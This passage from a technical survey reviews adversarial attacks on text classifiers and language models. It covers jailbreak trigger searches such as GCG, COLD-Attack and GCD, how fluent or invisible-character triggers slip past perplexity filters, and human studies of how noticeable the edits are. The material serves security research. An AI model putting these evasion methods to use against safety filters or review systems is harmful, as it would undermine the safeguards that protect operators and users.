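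The design of transformers doesn't guarantee any of these conditions. Their weights can have any sign, and attention lets one word change how much another matters. If a classifier has learned to associate "must try" with five stars, changing "never return" to "must return" or "never try" may not raise the five-star score, while changing both words raises it a lot. A greedy search that changes one word at a time may therefore never make either change.

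Experimental results are mixed. Lei and colleagues compared three searches on a convolutional network with two labels, allowing each search to replace up to 20% of the words. The network randomly dropped some of its units even during testing, so the theorem did not cover it either.

| Texts | Following the gradient's linear estimate | Greedy, one word at a time | Greedy, up to five words at a time |
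|---|---|---|---|
| News, real or fake | 12.8% | 28.4% | 45.4% |
| Emails, spam or not | 3.4% | 24.9% | 45.3% |
| Yelp reviews | 9.1% | 45.0% | 55.9% |

In the linear estimate, each word contributes a fixed amount, so the attacker can simply take the largest contributions, but the answer is often wrong for the real classifier. Ordinary greedy search did better but still missed many edits found by a third method, which used the gradient to pick up to five words and tested their substitutes in combination. Lei and colleagues suggest that randomly dropping units hid the small gains from changing single words.

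Greedy search did better on BERT, a transformer, than one would expect from the theory. In the tests from *Searching for a Search Method* described above, its success rate was 84% to 96% as high as that of particle swarm, the strongest search tried, though an exhaustive search might have succeeded more often. Those attacks swap words in an existing review, where many single changes help a little. Forcing an exact string with a trigger probably depends much more on tokens working together. GCG also changes one token at a time, but the guarantee doesn't cover it.

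## How much success is lost when an attack must look natural

Requiring an attack to look natural rules out some triggers and edits that would otherwise work, so the best natural-looking attack can't succeed more often than the best unrestricted one. The size of the loss is harder to determine, because researchers can measure only the attacks their searches find, and a search may miss effective attacks that look natural.

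The requirement to look natural matters only if a person or a program checks the input. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, argue that people don't check what goes into a language model, so making a trigger invisible has little value. That is reasonable for a private chat, but people read restaurant reviews, and the booking site can also filter them.

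### Measuring stealth automatically

The simplest measure is the share of words changed. If an attack only replaces words, the share for a text of $n$ words is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[x'_i \neq x_i]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a changed word and 0 otherwise. Replacing one word in a ten-word review gives 10%.

Embedding similarity is an attempt to measure meaning. A model turns each text into a vector $e$, and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

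$$\mathrm{sim}(x, x') = \frac{e(x) \cdot e(x')}{\lVert e(x)\rVert\,\lVert e(x')\rVert}$$

The similarity equals 1 when the vectors point the same way. *COLD-Attack* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses the average of the token embeddings as $e$. If each token's embedding is the same in every context, the average ignores word order, so "hot, not cold" and "cold, not hot" have a similarity of 1. BERTScore reduces this problem by matching individual words between the two texts, using embeddings that depend on the surrounding words.

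For perplexity, Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, use the standard formula for a text of $t$ tokens:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\Big)$$

If the model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.25, the product is 0.0125 and the perplexity is the cube root of 1/0.0125, or about 4.3. On average, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.3 equally likely tokens.

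A sentence can have low perplexity even after an edit changes its meaning. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-2 gives "This film is good" a perplexity of 137, "This film is bad" 237, and "This film is goodd" 1,045. Reversing the verdict raises perplexity much less than adding a letter does, and the paper warns against using perplexity to judge whether an edit is noticeable.

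Averaging perplexity over a whole text can also hide a short trigger. Suppose a review has 80 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 20, and the attacker adds ten gibberish tokens with a perplexity of about 8,100. The perplexity of the combined text is only 39. A windowed filter avoids this by splitting the text into chunks of, for example, ten tokens and flagging the text if any chunk's perplexity is too high.

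### Limits, penalties and filters

Attackers and researchers use these measures in different ways. A hard threshold rejects every candidate that exceeds it during the search, as when Alzantot and colleagues capped the words changed in a film review at 20%. A penalty adds the weighted measure to the loss, so the search can trade some success for fluency. A filter applied afterwards discards finished attacks that look suspicious. If the attacker didn't know about the filter, the result shows how well it catches attacks that weren't designed to evade it. Attackers who prepare for the filter may have a very different success rate.

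The weight on a penalty determines which attack the search selects. In an invented example, a search for a trigger that makes the booking site's model reply "Best noodles in town" has found four candidates. The search selects the candidate with the lowest score, $-\log p + \beta \log \mathrm{PPL}$, where $p$ is the chance of the target reply, $\mathrm{PPL}$ is the trigger's perplexity, and $\beta$ is the penalty weight.

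| Trigger | Chance of target | Perplexity | Score, $\beta = 0.1$ | Score, $\beta = 0.3$ | Score, $\beta = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 3,000 | **0.91** | 2.51 | 6.51 |
| B | 60% | 300 | 1.08 | **2.22** | 5.07 |
| C | 30% | 100 | 1.66 | 2.59 | 4.89 |
| D | 20% | 40 | 1.98 | 2.72 | **4.56** |

As the weight rises from 0.1 to 0.8, the choice moves from A to B to D. Plotting the chance of success against perplexity for these choices shows success falling sharply as the triggers become more fluent. No weight selects C, although it is the best choice under a hard perplexity limit of 100, so a penalty and a threshold can give different estimates of how much success is lost with the same set of triggers.

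The curve shows only the triggers this search found. If a better search found a fifth trigger with an 85% chance of success and a perplexity of 60, most of the apparent loss in success from requiring fluent text would disappear. Much of the disagreement about stealth is over whether such triggers exist.

### Perplexity filters against gibberish triggers

In 2023 it seemed that perplexity might be enough to stop optimised triggers. Alon and Kamfonas ran GCG on Vicuna-7B, collected about 1,400 prompts that ended in a trigger, and measured their perplexity with GPT-2. Nearly 90% scored above 1,000, and all the relevant ones scored above 200. (They set aside prompts in which the trigger was still the row of placeholder tokens that GCG starts from.)

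Some ordinary prompts had perplexity ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these prompts were very short, and others contained code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on both perplexity and length, since a prompt with a trigger is rarely short. On test data it caught 355 of 359 machine-generated attacks but missed all 23 human-written ones, because they read like normal text.

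Jain and colleagues tested attackers who know about the filter. They first ran GCG, without requiring fluent text, against five models with six or seven billion parameters. On Vicuna-7B it succeeded 79% of the time, but no attack passed a filter set just high enough to let through every request in their dataset without a trigger. On the other four models, its success rate ranged from 4% to 96%, and at most 1% of the attacks passed. The plain filter also flagged 6% of normal instructions, and the windowed version flagged 9%.

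Next they added a perplexity penalty to the attack:

$$L = (1 - \alpha)\,L_{\text{target}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{ppl}}$$

As $\alpha$ rose, the success rate fell quickly to about the level of requests with no trigger. With $\alpha = 0.1$, almost every attack passed the plain filter, but most failed the windowed one. Trigger length also mattered.

| Trigger length ($\alpha = 0.1$) | Attack success rate | Passed the windowed filter |
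|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 32% | 17% |
| 10 tokens | 52% | 32% |
| 5 tokens | 34% | 27% |

If succeeding and passing the filter were unrelated, about 17% of the ten-token attacks would have done both. The ten-token trigger did better than the 20-token one on both measures, so at least part of the 20-token attack's poor result came from the search rather than from a conflict between success and fluency. Jain and colleagues attributed the result to the optimiser, which couldn't satisfy both terms of the loss at once, and left open whether stronger optimisers would change it.

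Other researchers soon found attacks that could pass such a filter. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) tested attacks with a harmless goal, making models write the word "purple". A perplexity filter separated ordinary GCG triggers perfectly from natural prompts. But inputs from an attack designed to evade the filter had much lower perplexity than the natural prompts, so no threshold could catch them without also blocking ordinary users.

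Filters can also remove suspicious words, an approach that *LinkPrompt* (2024) tested on triggers for classifiers. The filter deletes each word in turn and measures how far the perplexity falls, because removing a word that doesn't belong should make the text more natural. In all but one test, the filter reduced the success of LinkPrompt's triggers less than that of an older method's triggers, which read less naturally. But when the triggers were weak, the filter raised their success rate and sharply reduced the classifier's accuracy on the tasks.

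### Counting word pairs instead

When researchers compare attacks by perplexity, the result depends on which model they use to compute it. Guo, Yu and colleagues use Vicuna-7B, Alon and Kamfonas use GPT-2, and other studies use the model under attack. Boreiko and colleagues (2024) object in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* that these scores aren't comparable across models and that nobody can see why a text received a particular score.

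Their alternative uses counts of short word sequences in a very large body of text. With pairs of tokens, the probability of a token given the one before it is

$$p(x_i \mid x_{i-1}) = \frac{\mathrm{count}(x_{i-1}\,x_i)}{\mathrm{count}(x_{i-1})}$$

and the perplexity formula stays the same. If "cold" occurs a million times and "soup" follows it 2,000 times, the probability of "soup" after "cold" is 0.002. A small correction keeps pairs that never occur from having a probability of zero. When this filter flags a review, the site's owner can look up exactly which pair of tokens was so rare.

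Boreiko and colleagues combined this filter with a limit on computation and adapted popular attacks to work within both. Success rates against recent models were lower than earlier papers had reported, so some of the earlier success did depend on unnatural text. But attacks that search token by token, as GCG does, held up better than attacks in which a language model writes the text. The successful attacks relied on rare pairs, including some typical of code or Reddit posts. A trigger can therefore pass as text that someone might have written and still look odd in a restaurant review.

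### SemAttack: restricting the words

An attack on a classifier can stay natural by choosing only from approved substitutes. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *SemAttack*, built three lists of substitutes for each word. One contains typos and another contains WordNet synonyms. The third comes from BERT, which gives a word a different embedding in each sentence, so that "experienced" has neighbours such as "skilled" when it describes a person and "encountered" when it is a verb. The attack minimises

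$$\lVert e^* \rVert + c\, g(x')$$

where $e^*$ is the change to the embeddings and $g$ is the margin loss that T3 uses for a chosen label. After each step, the attack replaces each word with the listed substitute nearest to its shifted embedding, or leaves it alone.

The model under attack was a BERT classifier that predicts star ratings from one to five. The targeted attack aimed for five stars on bad reviews and one star on the rest. In one example, changing "experienced" to "skilled" in a remark about sales staff moved the prediction from one star to five. The table gives success rates, with the share of words changed in brackets.

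| Permitted substitutes | Any wrong rating | Chosen rating |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | 42.4% (4.7%) | 9.3% (9.1%) |
| WordNet synonyms | 84.6% (6.7%) | 69.3% (13.9%) |
| Neighbours in BERT | 91.3% (4.7%) | 79.7% (11.1%) |
| All three lists | 97.6% (4.3%) | 93.8% (10.2%) |
| HotFlip, for comparison | 71.5% (14.9%) | 24.0% (44.9%) |

With all three lists, demanding a chosen rating cost only four points of success, but the attack had to change more than twice as many words. The perplexity rose too, from about 35 to between 50 and 63. For an attacker who has to go unnoticed, a comparison of success rates alone understates what a specific target costs. (The untargeted rates also count reviews that BERT already got wrong. Excluding them would lower the rate for typos to about 18% and the rate for all three lists to about 97%.)

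As the weight $c$ increased from 1 to 10,000, targeted success and the share of changed words both rose at first, but beyond $c = 100$ success fell while the number of changes stayed high. The margin by which the target label must win strongly affected the number of changes but barely affected success, so a badly chosen margin damages the text with little gain in success. When Wang, Xu and colleagues allowed more substitutes per word, success rose and the perplexity of the English texts fell, because the search could find more swaps that were both effective and natural.

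More freedom did not always help. BERT-Attack, an older method, considers 48 substitutes per word, while SemAttack averages about 12. In black-box tests on the same classifier, BERT-Attack succeeded much more often when any wrong rating counted (95.4% against 67.5%), but when the attack had to produce a chosen rating, the two succeeded about equally often (71.1% and 72.4%). Wang, Xu and colleagues noticed that BERT-Attack sometimes replaced a word with its antonym. This may explain some of its lead, because a classifier that changes its rating because the meaning changed hasn't been fooled.

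### COLD-Attack: optimising for fluency from the start

COLD-Attack targets language models and treats fluency as part of the search. It gives every position in the trigger a score for each token in the vocabulary, as a relaxation method does, and lowers a weighted sum:

$$E = \lambda_1 E_{\text{target}} + \lambda_2 E_{\text{fluency}} + \dots$$

The first term is the token-forcing loss for an agreeable opening. The second is small when the scores at each position match what a language model would predict from the earlier positions. Other terms can keep the text close to an existing sentence, using the embedding similarity above, or make it include chosen keywords. Each step moves the scores down the gradient and adds a little random noise to help the search leave bad regions. A language model turns the scores into readable words only at the end.

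Guo, Yu and colleagues compared it with GCG and a version of GCG with a perplexity penalty. They used 50 requests of the kind that developers train models to refuse, and GPT-4 judged the replies. Each cell gives the success rate, with average perplexity in brackets.

| Model | GCG | GCG with penalty | COLD-Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 92% (822) | 70% (78) | 86% (33) | 30% |
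| Guanaco-7B | 84% (407) | 68% (51) | 84% (31) | 26% |
| Mistral-7B | 42% (814) | 32% (123) | 90% (26) | 4% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 68% (5,740) | 28% (1,142) | 66% (25) | 4% |

Adding a fluency penalty to GCG lowered its success rate by 10 to 40 percentage points, and the text was still less fluent than COLD-Attack's. COLD-Attack was never more than six points below plain GCG and beat it by 48 points on Mistral, with text about as predictable as ordinary writing. The GCG results alone would therefore overstate how much success is lost by making an attack fluent. Each request counts for two points, so the small gaps amount to only one to three requests.

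The Mistral result is partly due to GCG's stopping rule. GCG stopped as soon as the reply contained no standard refusal phrase, which happened for all 50 requests, but GPT-4 accepted only 21 of the replies as successes. If GCG had continued until the reply was useful, the gap would probably have been smaller. COLD-Attack was also about ten times faster, taking roughly 20 minutes per request compared with more than three hours for GCG.

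The study used models from 2023. It counted any reply that met the request as a success, so it doesn't show whether COLD-Attack could force an exact sentence. Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, whose 2026 attack is described next, argue that relaxation methods lose precision when they turn scores back into words, which would matter most for exact targets.

### Greedy Coordinate Diffusion: fluent candidates, exact tests

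Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*, kept GCG's habit of testing real tokens but replaced its source of candidates. GCG's gradient ranks tokens by their estimated effect on the loss, whether or not they fit the sentence. The new attack, GCD, gets its candidates from a diffusion language model, which fills in blanks using the text on both sides. The search works as follows:

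1. Start with a prompt of 80 blanks.
2. Pick a quarter of the positions at random, and for each one take the 32 tokens that the diffusion model considers most likely there.
3. Form many versions of the prompt, each with one such token in place, and let the diffusion model fill any remaining blanks provisionally, because the model under attack can't read blanks.
4. Score each version by its token-forcing loss plus 0.1 times its perplexity term, after rescaling both to run from 0 to 1 within the batch.
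5. Keep the token from the version with the lowest score, discard the provisional filling, and repeat up to 800 times.

GCD made Llama 3 8B begin with the exact target opening for all 48 test requests, but for only 42% of them without the provisional filling. When the search chose its tokens at random instead of by score, Llama never produced the opening, so the diffusion model supplies fluent text but can't force an output by itself.

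The table gives attack success rates before and after a perplexity filter, with success judged by a classifier that reads the whole reply. The filter used the attacked model to compute each prompt's perplexity, with a limit that 90% of ordinary prompts pass.

| Model | GCG, before → after | GCD, before → after | GCD's average perplexity | Filter's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% → 0% | 85.4% → 85.4% | 78 | 378 |
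| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.8% → 0% | 97.9% → 97.9% | 105 | 536 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.1% → 0% | 100% → 100% | 44 | 245 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.2% → 0% | 70.8% → 70.8% | 66 | 304 |

The filter did not reduce GCD's success rate, but it cut GCG's to zero. The GCG figures on the Llama models are a poor baseline because each attack had only an hour and the researchers had compressed the models to save memory. On an uncompressed Llama 3 8B, GCG succeeded 25% of the time. The comparisons on Qwen and Mistral are more informative. On those models, GCD's fluent text succeeded more often than GCG's gibberish even before the filter was applied.

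The diffusion model didn't make the prompts fluent enough on its own. When Turbal and colleagues removed the perplexity penalty on Llama 3 8B, average perplexity rose from 78 to 949 and success after filtering fell from 85.4% to 16.7%. They reported only the filtered rate without the penalty, so the test shows that the penalty is needed to pass the filter but not how much it lowers success before filtering.

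GCD's prompts had a higher perplexity for Qwen, which is easy to attack, than for Llama 3 8B, which is harder. Turbal and colleagues attribute this to early stopping. They say the search succeeds sooner on Qwen and ends before the penalty has had time to improve the text. If so, the prompts for Qwen did not have to be less fluent to succeed.

### When a language model writes the attack

An attacker who has a language model write the attack doesn't need an optimiser that tries to imitate fluent text. In Turbal and colleagues' tests, the filter did not change the success rates of TAP and PAIR, in which a language model drafts and redrafts the attack, on any of the four models. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) also found, with Google's models, that a perplexity threshold worked extremely well against gibberish triggers from a beam search but poorly against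 attacks in readable language. According to the paper, the threshold is also likely to raise false alarms on emails that contain code, web addresses or mathematics.

Fluent attacks also work on classifiers. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) tested BEAST, which builds its trigger from likely next tokens, against Qwen2.5 models that sort texts into two classes. The attack raised the average perplexity of only 9 of 21 texts, and the highest perplexity within the text in only 2. Ordinary texts varied so much in perplexity that any threshold for detecting attacks would have produced many false alarms or many misses.

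A language model can also learn to write natural-looking attacks. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a model to write instructions that lead a second model to produce answers a judge model scores highly. The paper tested these answers with a windowed filter, set to flag at most 5% of untouched answers, and with human annotators, who flagged the attack answers hardly more often than untouched ones.

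These results suggest that the loss in 2023 came mostly from the optimiser. Fluent attacks may still have a drawback, because writing freely can change what the attacker gets. Turbal and colleagues argue that attacks which rephrase a request tend to dilute it, so the model answers a milder question. On the booking site, a well-written review might get the model to call the restaurant pleasant when the attacker wanted "Best noodles in town".

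### Where the loss is unavoidable

For some targets, requiring a fluent trigger reduces success no matter how good the search is. Every trigger of $m$ tokens with a perplexity of at most $P$ has a probability of at least $P^{-m}$ under the language model. Since these probabilities add up to at most one, there can be no more than $P^m$ such triggers. With greedy decoding, each trigger gives one output, so these triggers can produce at most $P^m$ different outputs.

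The benchmark by Panfilov and colleagues described above uses 15-token triggers and targets of ten random tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $3 \times 10^{70}$ possible triggers and $10^{47}$ possible targets, so there could be a trigger for every target. If the trigger's perplexity must be at most 50, there are at most $50^{15}$ triggers, or about $3 \times 10^{25}$, so at most one target in $3 \times 10^{21}$ can have one. To have enough triggers for every target under this limit, an attacker would need at least $\log 50{,}000 / \log 50$, or 2.8, trigger tokens per target token, which makes 28 for a ten-token target.

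A plausible opening or a recommendation differs from an arbitrary string because the model is already fairly likely to write it and many different triggers may lead to it. Even a small set of fluent triggers can therefore include good ones. COLD-Attack and GCD were tested only on targets of this kind. Requiring a natural-looking trigger thus severely reduces success for arbitrary strings, but apparently reduces it only slightly for text the model might have written anyway. Neither study tried an exact ordinary sentence, so the loss for that kind of target is unknown. A longer trigger makes the counting limit less strict, but it is also easier to notice in a short review.

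### Hidden from readers, plain to a program

A perplexity filter can flag text that looks completely normal to a human reader. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) attacked text models with edits that are invisible on screen. Some insert zero-width characters, and others replace a letter with an identical-looking one from another alphabet. A reader still sees "cold", but the model receives different characters and may split them into pieces it never learned to connect with temperature. One such edit could noticeably damage a model's output, and three were enough to break most of the models tested.

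These attacks would do well in any test that asks people to spot the difference, because the changes are invisible, but they are among the easiest for a program to catch. *Fall of Giants* (2021), which used zero-width characters against commercial text services, found 24 characters that an attacker could use. A program can search a review for them instantly, without a language model or a threshold to tune. Boucher and colleagues put a tool on their website that checks pasted text for invisible edits. Some of these characters have legitimate uses, such as joining the parts of an emoji, so a site might do better to remove them before classification than to reject the review. Lookalike letters take slightly more work to catch, because the program needs a table that maps each one to the ordinary letter.

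An easy check protects only the systems that run it. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (Salman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested altered messages on messaging apps, commercial spam-detection services and public spam classifiers, using only edits that survived delivery between real phones. All were vulnerable. Because spam filters have only two labels, every spam message that gets past one counts as a targeted success.

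Retraining helped less than checking the characters directly probably would. When Salman and colleagues trained their own classifiers on altered messages, the classifiers were protected almost as well against similar edits but much less against lookalike letters. Combining several classifiers that split text into tokens differently, and flagging a message even when only a minority of them classified it as spam, provided much of the missing protection. It also flagged more ordinary messages as spam, which is a serious problem when the message is a bank's login code.

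## What human readers notice, and how people do as attackers

Researchers use word counts, embedding similarity and perplexity as substitutes for human readers because asking people is slow and expensive, according to *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023).

Researchers who do ask people usually check whether the label still holds, whether the edit kept the meaning, and whether the text looks altered. To check the label, they show readers only the edited review and ask whether it is positive or negative. To check the meaning, they have readers compare it with the original. To check whether the text looks altered, they shuffle original and edited texts together and have readers guess which ones a computer has changed.

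An edit can read naturally without preserving the original meaning, or the reverse. If "the waiter was rude" becomes "the waiter was slow", the review still reads naturally as a complaint, but about something else. If it becomes "the waiter was discourteous-looking", the meaning roughly survives, but the awkward wording makes the edit noticeable.

### Matching the thresholds to readers

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) studied texts that TextFooler had used to fool BERT and texts that the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues had used to fool an LSTM. The rated texts were film and business reviews with two possible labels, so targeted and untargeted attacks are the same. For each attack and dataset, ten crowd workers rated how far they agreed that the changes in 100 successful texts preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly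 disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers set the pass mark at 4 ("agree").

Readers' ratings averaged 3.28 for TextFooler's texts and 2.70 for the genetic attack's. Alzantot and colleagues had reported that their own readers found the edited texts similar to the originals. The wording of the question may explain part of the difference, because people tend to call two sentences similar when they share most of their words. One TextFooler edit changed a "surprisingly romantic ride" to a "surprisingly sappy motorbike".

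Workers also judged whether short film-review sentences were real or computer-altered. They flagged 57% of the altered sentences and 19% of the originals as altered, for an accuracy of 69.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search but tightened its constraints using readers' judgments. They asked workers which word pairs could replace each other without changing a sentence's meaning, and used the answers to raise the minimum cosine similarity between the old and new word from 0.5 to 0.9. They tried several minimums for the similarity of whole passages, had workers rate 100 texts at each, and chose 0.98. They also rejected any edit in which LanguageTool, a free grammar checker, found a new error. With these constraints, the average rating for meaning rose to about 4 on all three review datasets and readers' accuracy at spotting altered sentences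 fell to 58.8%, but the attack mostly stopped working.

| Texts | Labels | TextFooler's success rate | With the tighter constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 2 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Film-review sentences | 2 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 3 | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 3 | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Any wrong label counted as a success on the sentence pairs, so a targeted attack would have done no better. Removing the limit on word similarity raised success the most, back to between 53% and 87%. Removing only the limit on passage similarity raised it to between 23% and 45%, and removing only the grammar check added less than two percentage points. On the film-review sentences, the stronger genetic search reached 12.0% under the same constraints, compared with 10.6% for TextFooler's search, and used about 160 times as many queries.

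These figures don't measure how many reviews have an edit that readers would accept, because a fixed similarity limit rejects good swaps along with bad ones and both searches try only word swaps. But the original rates of 85% and above depended on edits that readers did not accept.

### A larger survey

Most papers that introduced word-level attacks had asked ten or fewer people to judge the altered texts, and some had asked nobody. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, surveyed 378 adults on more than 3,000 texts, using nine attacks on review classifiers that again had only two labels, positive and negative. Each participant first saw five altered and five original texts, one at a time, then four more altered texts with the number of changed words given, and finally those four beside their originals.

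Participants correctly labelled 88.8% of the original texts and 71.9% of the altered ones. They judged 21.4% of the originals and 60.3% of the altered texts to be computer-altered. If the two judgements were independent, about 29% of the altered texts would be both labelled correctly and judged unaltered, compared with 70% of the originals.

The attacks differed greatly in how often participants still agreed with the original label. Agreement was only 55.4%, barely above chance, for BAE and CLARE, which take replacement words from a language model. It was 85.9% for TextFooler, close to the rate for unedited text. No attack did nearly as well at avoiding suspicion, where the best score was 46.5%. Participants who knew how many words had changed identified 52.4% of the changed words.

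Clarity seems to affect suspicion most. Participants suspected 86.8% of the altered texts whose meaning they rated "not clear" and 25.5% of those they rated "very clear". Changing more words made a text more suspicious but did not make readers more likely to label it differently.

Dyrmishi and colleagues report that texts with grammar errors were less suspicious than texts without them (44.6% against 73.0%), but this may be a mistake in the analysis. The questionnaire asked whether the text respected the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant that it had no errors. If the analysis counted each "yes" as an error, the true result is the reverse, as one would expect. That mistake would also explain why BERT-Attack apparently had the fewest errors when people saw its texts alone and the most when they saw the originals too.

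### Synonym attacks that don't use synonyms

*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) bears on why readers so often object to attacks that are supposed to swap synonyms. It examined the words themselves, without raters, in 4,140 texts with which PWWS, the WordNet attack, had fooled a BERT classifier on AG's News. The attack was untargeted, and the classifier has four labels.

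WordNet groups a word's synonyms by sense. "Recommend" can mean praising something, with the synonym "commend", or pushing for something, with the synonym "urge". PWWS does not distinguish between these senses, so it can turn "I highly recommend it" into "I highly urge it". It replaced 26,600 words, only about 20% of them with a synonym in the right sense, about 75% with a synonym in the wrong sense, and most of the rest with another form of the same word.

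Attacks that draw candidates from other sources start with worse lists. Among a word's 30 nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted embeddings that TextFooler uses, an average of 0.22 were synonyms for the word's sense in context, and about one was a synonym for a different sense. When BERT predicted words to fill the gap instead, an average of 0.08 were synonyms for the sense in context, and the list sometimes included antonyms.

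The constraints on meaning and grammar don't catch these mistakes. When Chiang and Lee replaced words with antonyms, a standard sentence-similarity score fell about as much as it did with true synonyms. They also put an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms into each grammatical sentence, and the grammar checker LanguageTool found an average of 0.97 errors. Many of the remaining successes of Morris and colleagues' tightened attack depended on the checker missing swaps such as "film" to "films".

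WordNet is a strict standard, though, and a word that fails it may still do little harm. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, readers gave PWWS's texts the right label 74.8% of the time, but they rated them the least clear of all nine attacks and found 65.5% of them suspicious. "I highly urge it" still sounds favourable, but it doesn't sound like something a person would write.

### People as attackers

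*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) compares attacks by 43 crowd workers with attacks by four algorithms on the same 170 film reviews. The target was a classifier based on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. The workers could only replace words, and had to keep the sentiment and the grammar. After each try they saw the classifier's confidence, and colours marked the words that influenced it most. Other workers then rated the sentiment and naturalness of the altered reviews.

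| Attacker | Label flipped | Flipped texts that kept their sentiment | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 11 |
| Genetic attack | 38.2% | 86% | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 293 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 515 |
| Particle swarm | 100% | 82% | 140,956 |

(The query counts cover only successful attacks that kept the sentiment, and leave out the queries needed to colour the words.)

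Multiplying the two percentages shows that people flipped the label and kept the sentiment on about 28% of the reviews, compared with about 92% for TextFooler. Naturalness ratings didn't clearly differ between people and the algorithms. People's advantage was that they needed very few queries, perhaps because they knew which words carry sentiment. That knowledge may also have led them to change the sentiment, since doing so is the quickest way to flip a sentiment classifier's label.

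TextFooler's 93% concerns labels, while the poor ratings it received were for meaning. The two results are compatible because a long review can keep its label even when one sentence changes meaning. In one review, TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", which reverses the phrase, but raters still gave the review the lowest possible score for sentiment, presumably because the rest of it was damning.

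### True stories and invented ones

*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which attackers could rewrite the whole text to fool a classifier trained to tell true personal stories from invented ones. The classifier had only two labels, so every attack had a fixed target, either getting a true story classified as invented or an invented one classified as true. The attackers were 330 people and Llama 3.3, an open language model from 2024 that had done better at the task than the newer Gemma 4 and Qwen 3. Each attacker had up to ten attempts at a story and saw the classifier's label and confidence after each attempt.

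Pfründer and colleagues measured the damage by the classifier's AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen true story a higher "true" score than a randomly chosen invented one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.86 before the attacks, 0.59 after the human attacks and 0.77 after the model's attacks.

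The fall in AUC from 0.86 understates the attacks' effect, because the 0.86 covers all 505 test stories. Attackers received only stories that the classifier had labelled correctly with at least 80% confidence. Every true story in that group scored above every invented one, so their AUC before the attacks was 1.

The AUC also makes the model look like a much weaker attacker than it was. Here are the success rates in each direction:

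| Goal | People | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Make an invented story read as true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Make a true story read as invented | 52.2% | 4.2% |

Llama's rewrites nearly always made a story look truer to the classifier, whether it had been told to make the story look true or false. Suppose two true stories score 95% and 90% for "true", and two rewritten invented stories score 70% and 60%. The classifier calls all four true and is wrong about half of them, but the true stories still rank highest, so the AUC is 1. After the real attacks, the classifier was 48% accurate against human attackers and 46% accurate against Llama. Despite the AUC, Llama is the better choice for an attacker who only wants to pass off invented stories as true.

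Much of the model's success came from paraphrasing alone. When Pfründer and colleagues asked it only to paraphrase, without mentioning deception, 35.4% of the invented stories were labelled true. When they told it to deceive, the figure on the first attempt was 53.8%. To make a true story seem invented, people removed sensory detail and added words about thinking, and they did the opposite to make an invented story seem true. The model added detail and cut words about thinking in both cases.

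People needed 46% more attempts than the model to reach their largest change in the classifier's confidence, an average of 4.45 against 3.04. For the invented stories, they needed 76% more (4.21 against 2.39). For the true stories, the difference (4.70 against 3.87) was not statistically significant, though the model barely changed the classifier's confidence on those stories.

The human success rates also leave out some bad rewrites. A separate group of 349 raters judged whether each rewrite still fitted a summary of the story. On that basis Pfründer and colleagues dropped the 70 lowest-rated of 293 human rewrites and none of the model's. If all 70 counted as failures, people's success rate would fall from about 52% to 40%. This agrees with the 2021 experiment, in which people strayed further from the original than the algorithms did. (The 2026 paper describes that earlier result the other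 way round, as human edits staying valid more often.)

### Readers of attacks on language models

Researchers in 2025 studied similar questions about attacks on large language models, mostly with small groups of readers. In *Breaking the Reviewer*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) edited scientific papers to raise the scores they got from language models, such as GPT-4o, acting as peer reviewers. An attack succeeded if a paper's total score over several criteria rose by at least one point, which happened for 71% to 92% of papers in their main test. The attacks were not strictly targeted, because any higher total counted. Some successes may be noise, because the search tried dozens of versions of each paper and kept the highest-scoring one.

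In the reader test, 31 graduate students saw an edited paper beside the original and had to say which was which, or that they couldn't tell. Then they saw one edited paper, learned which method had changed it, and had to find the edited paragraph. The accuracy figures in the table appear to leave out students who said they couldn't tell.

| Edit | Couldn't tell which paper | Right, among the rest | Found the paragraph |
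|---|---|---|---|
| Misspellings | 55% | 62% | 96% |
| Stray punctuation | 41% | 88% | 69% |
| TextFooler's word swaps | 45% | 63% | 26% |
| BERT-Attack's word swaps | 72% | 50% | 8% |
| Sentences in biblical style | 24% | 73% | 21% |
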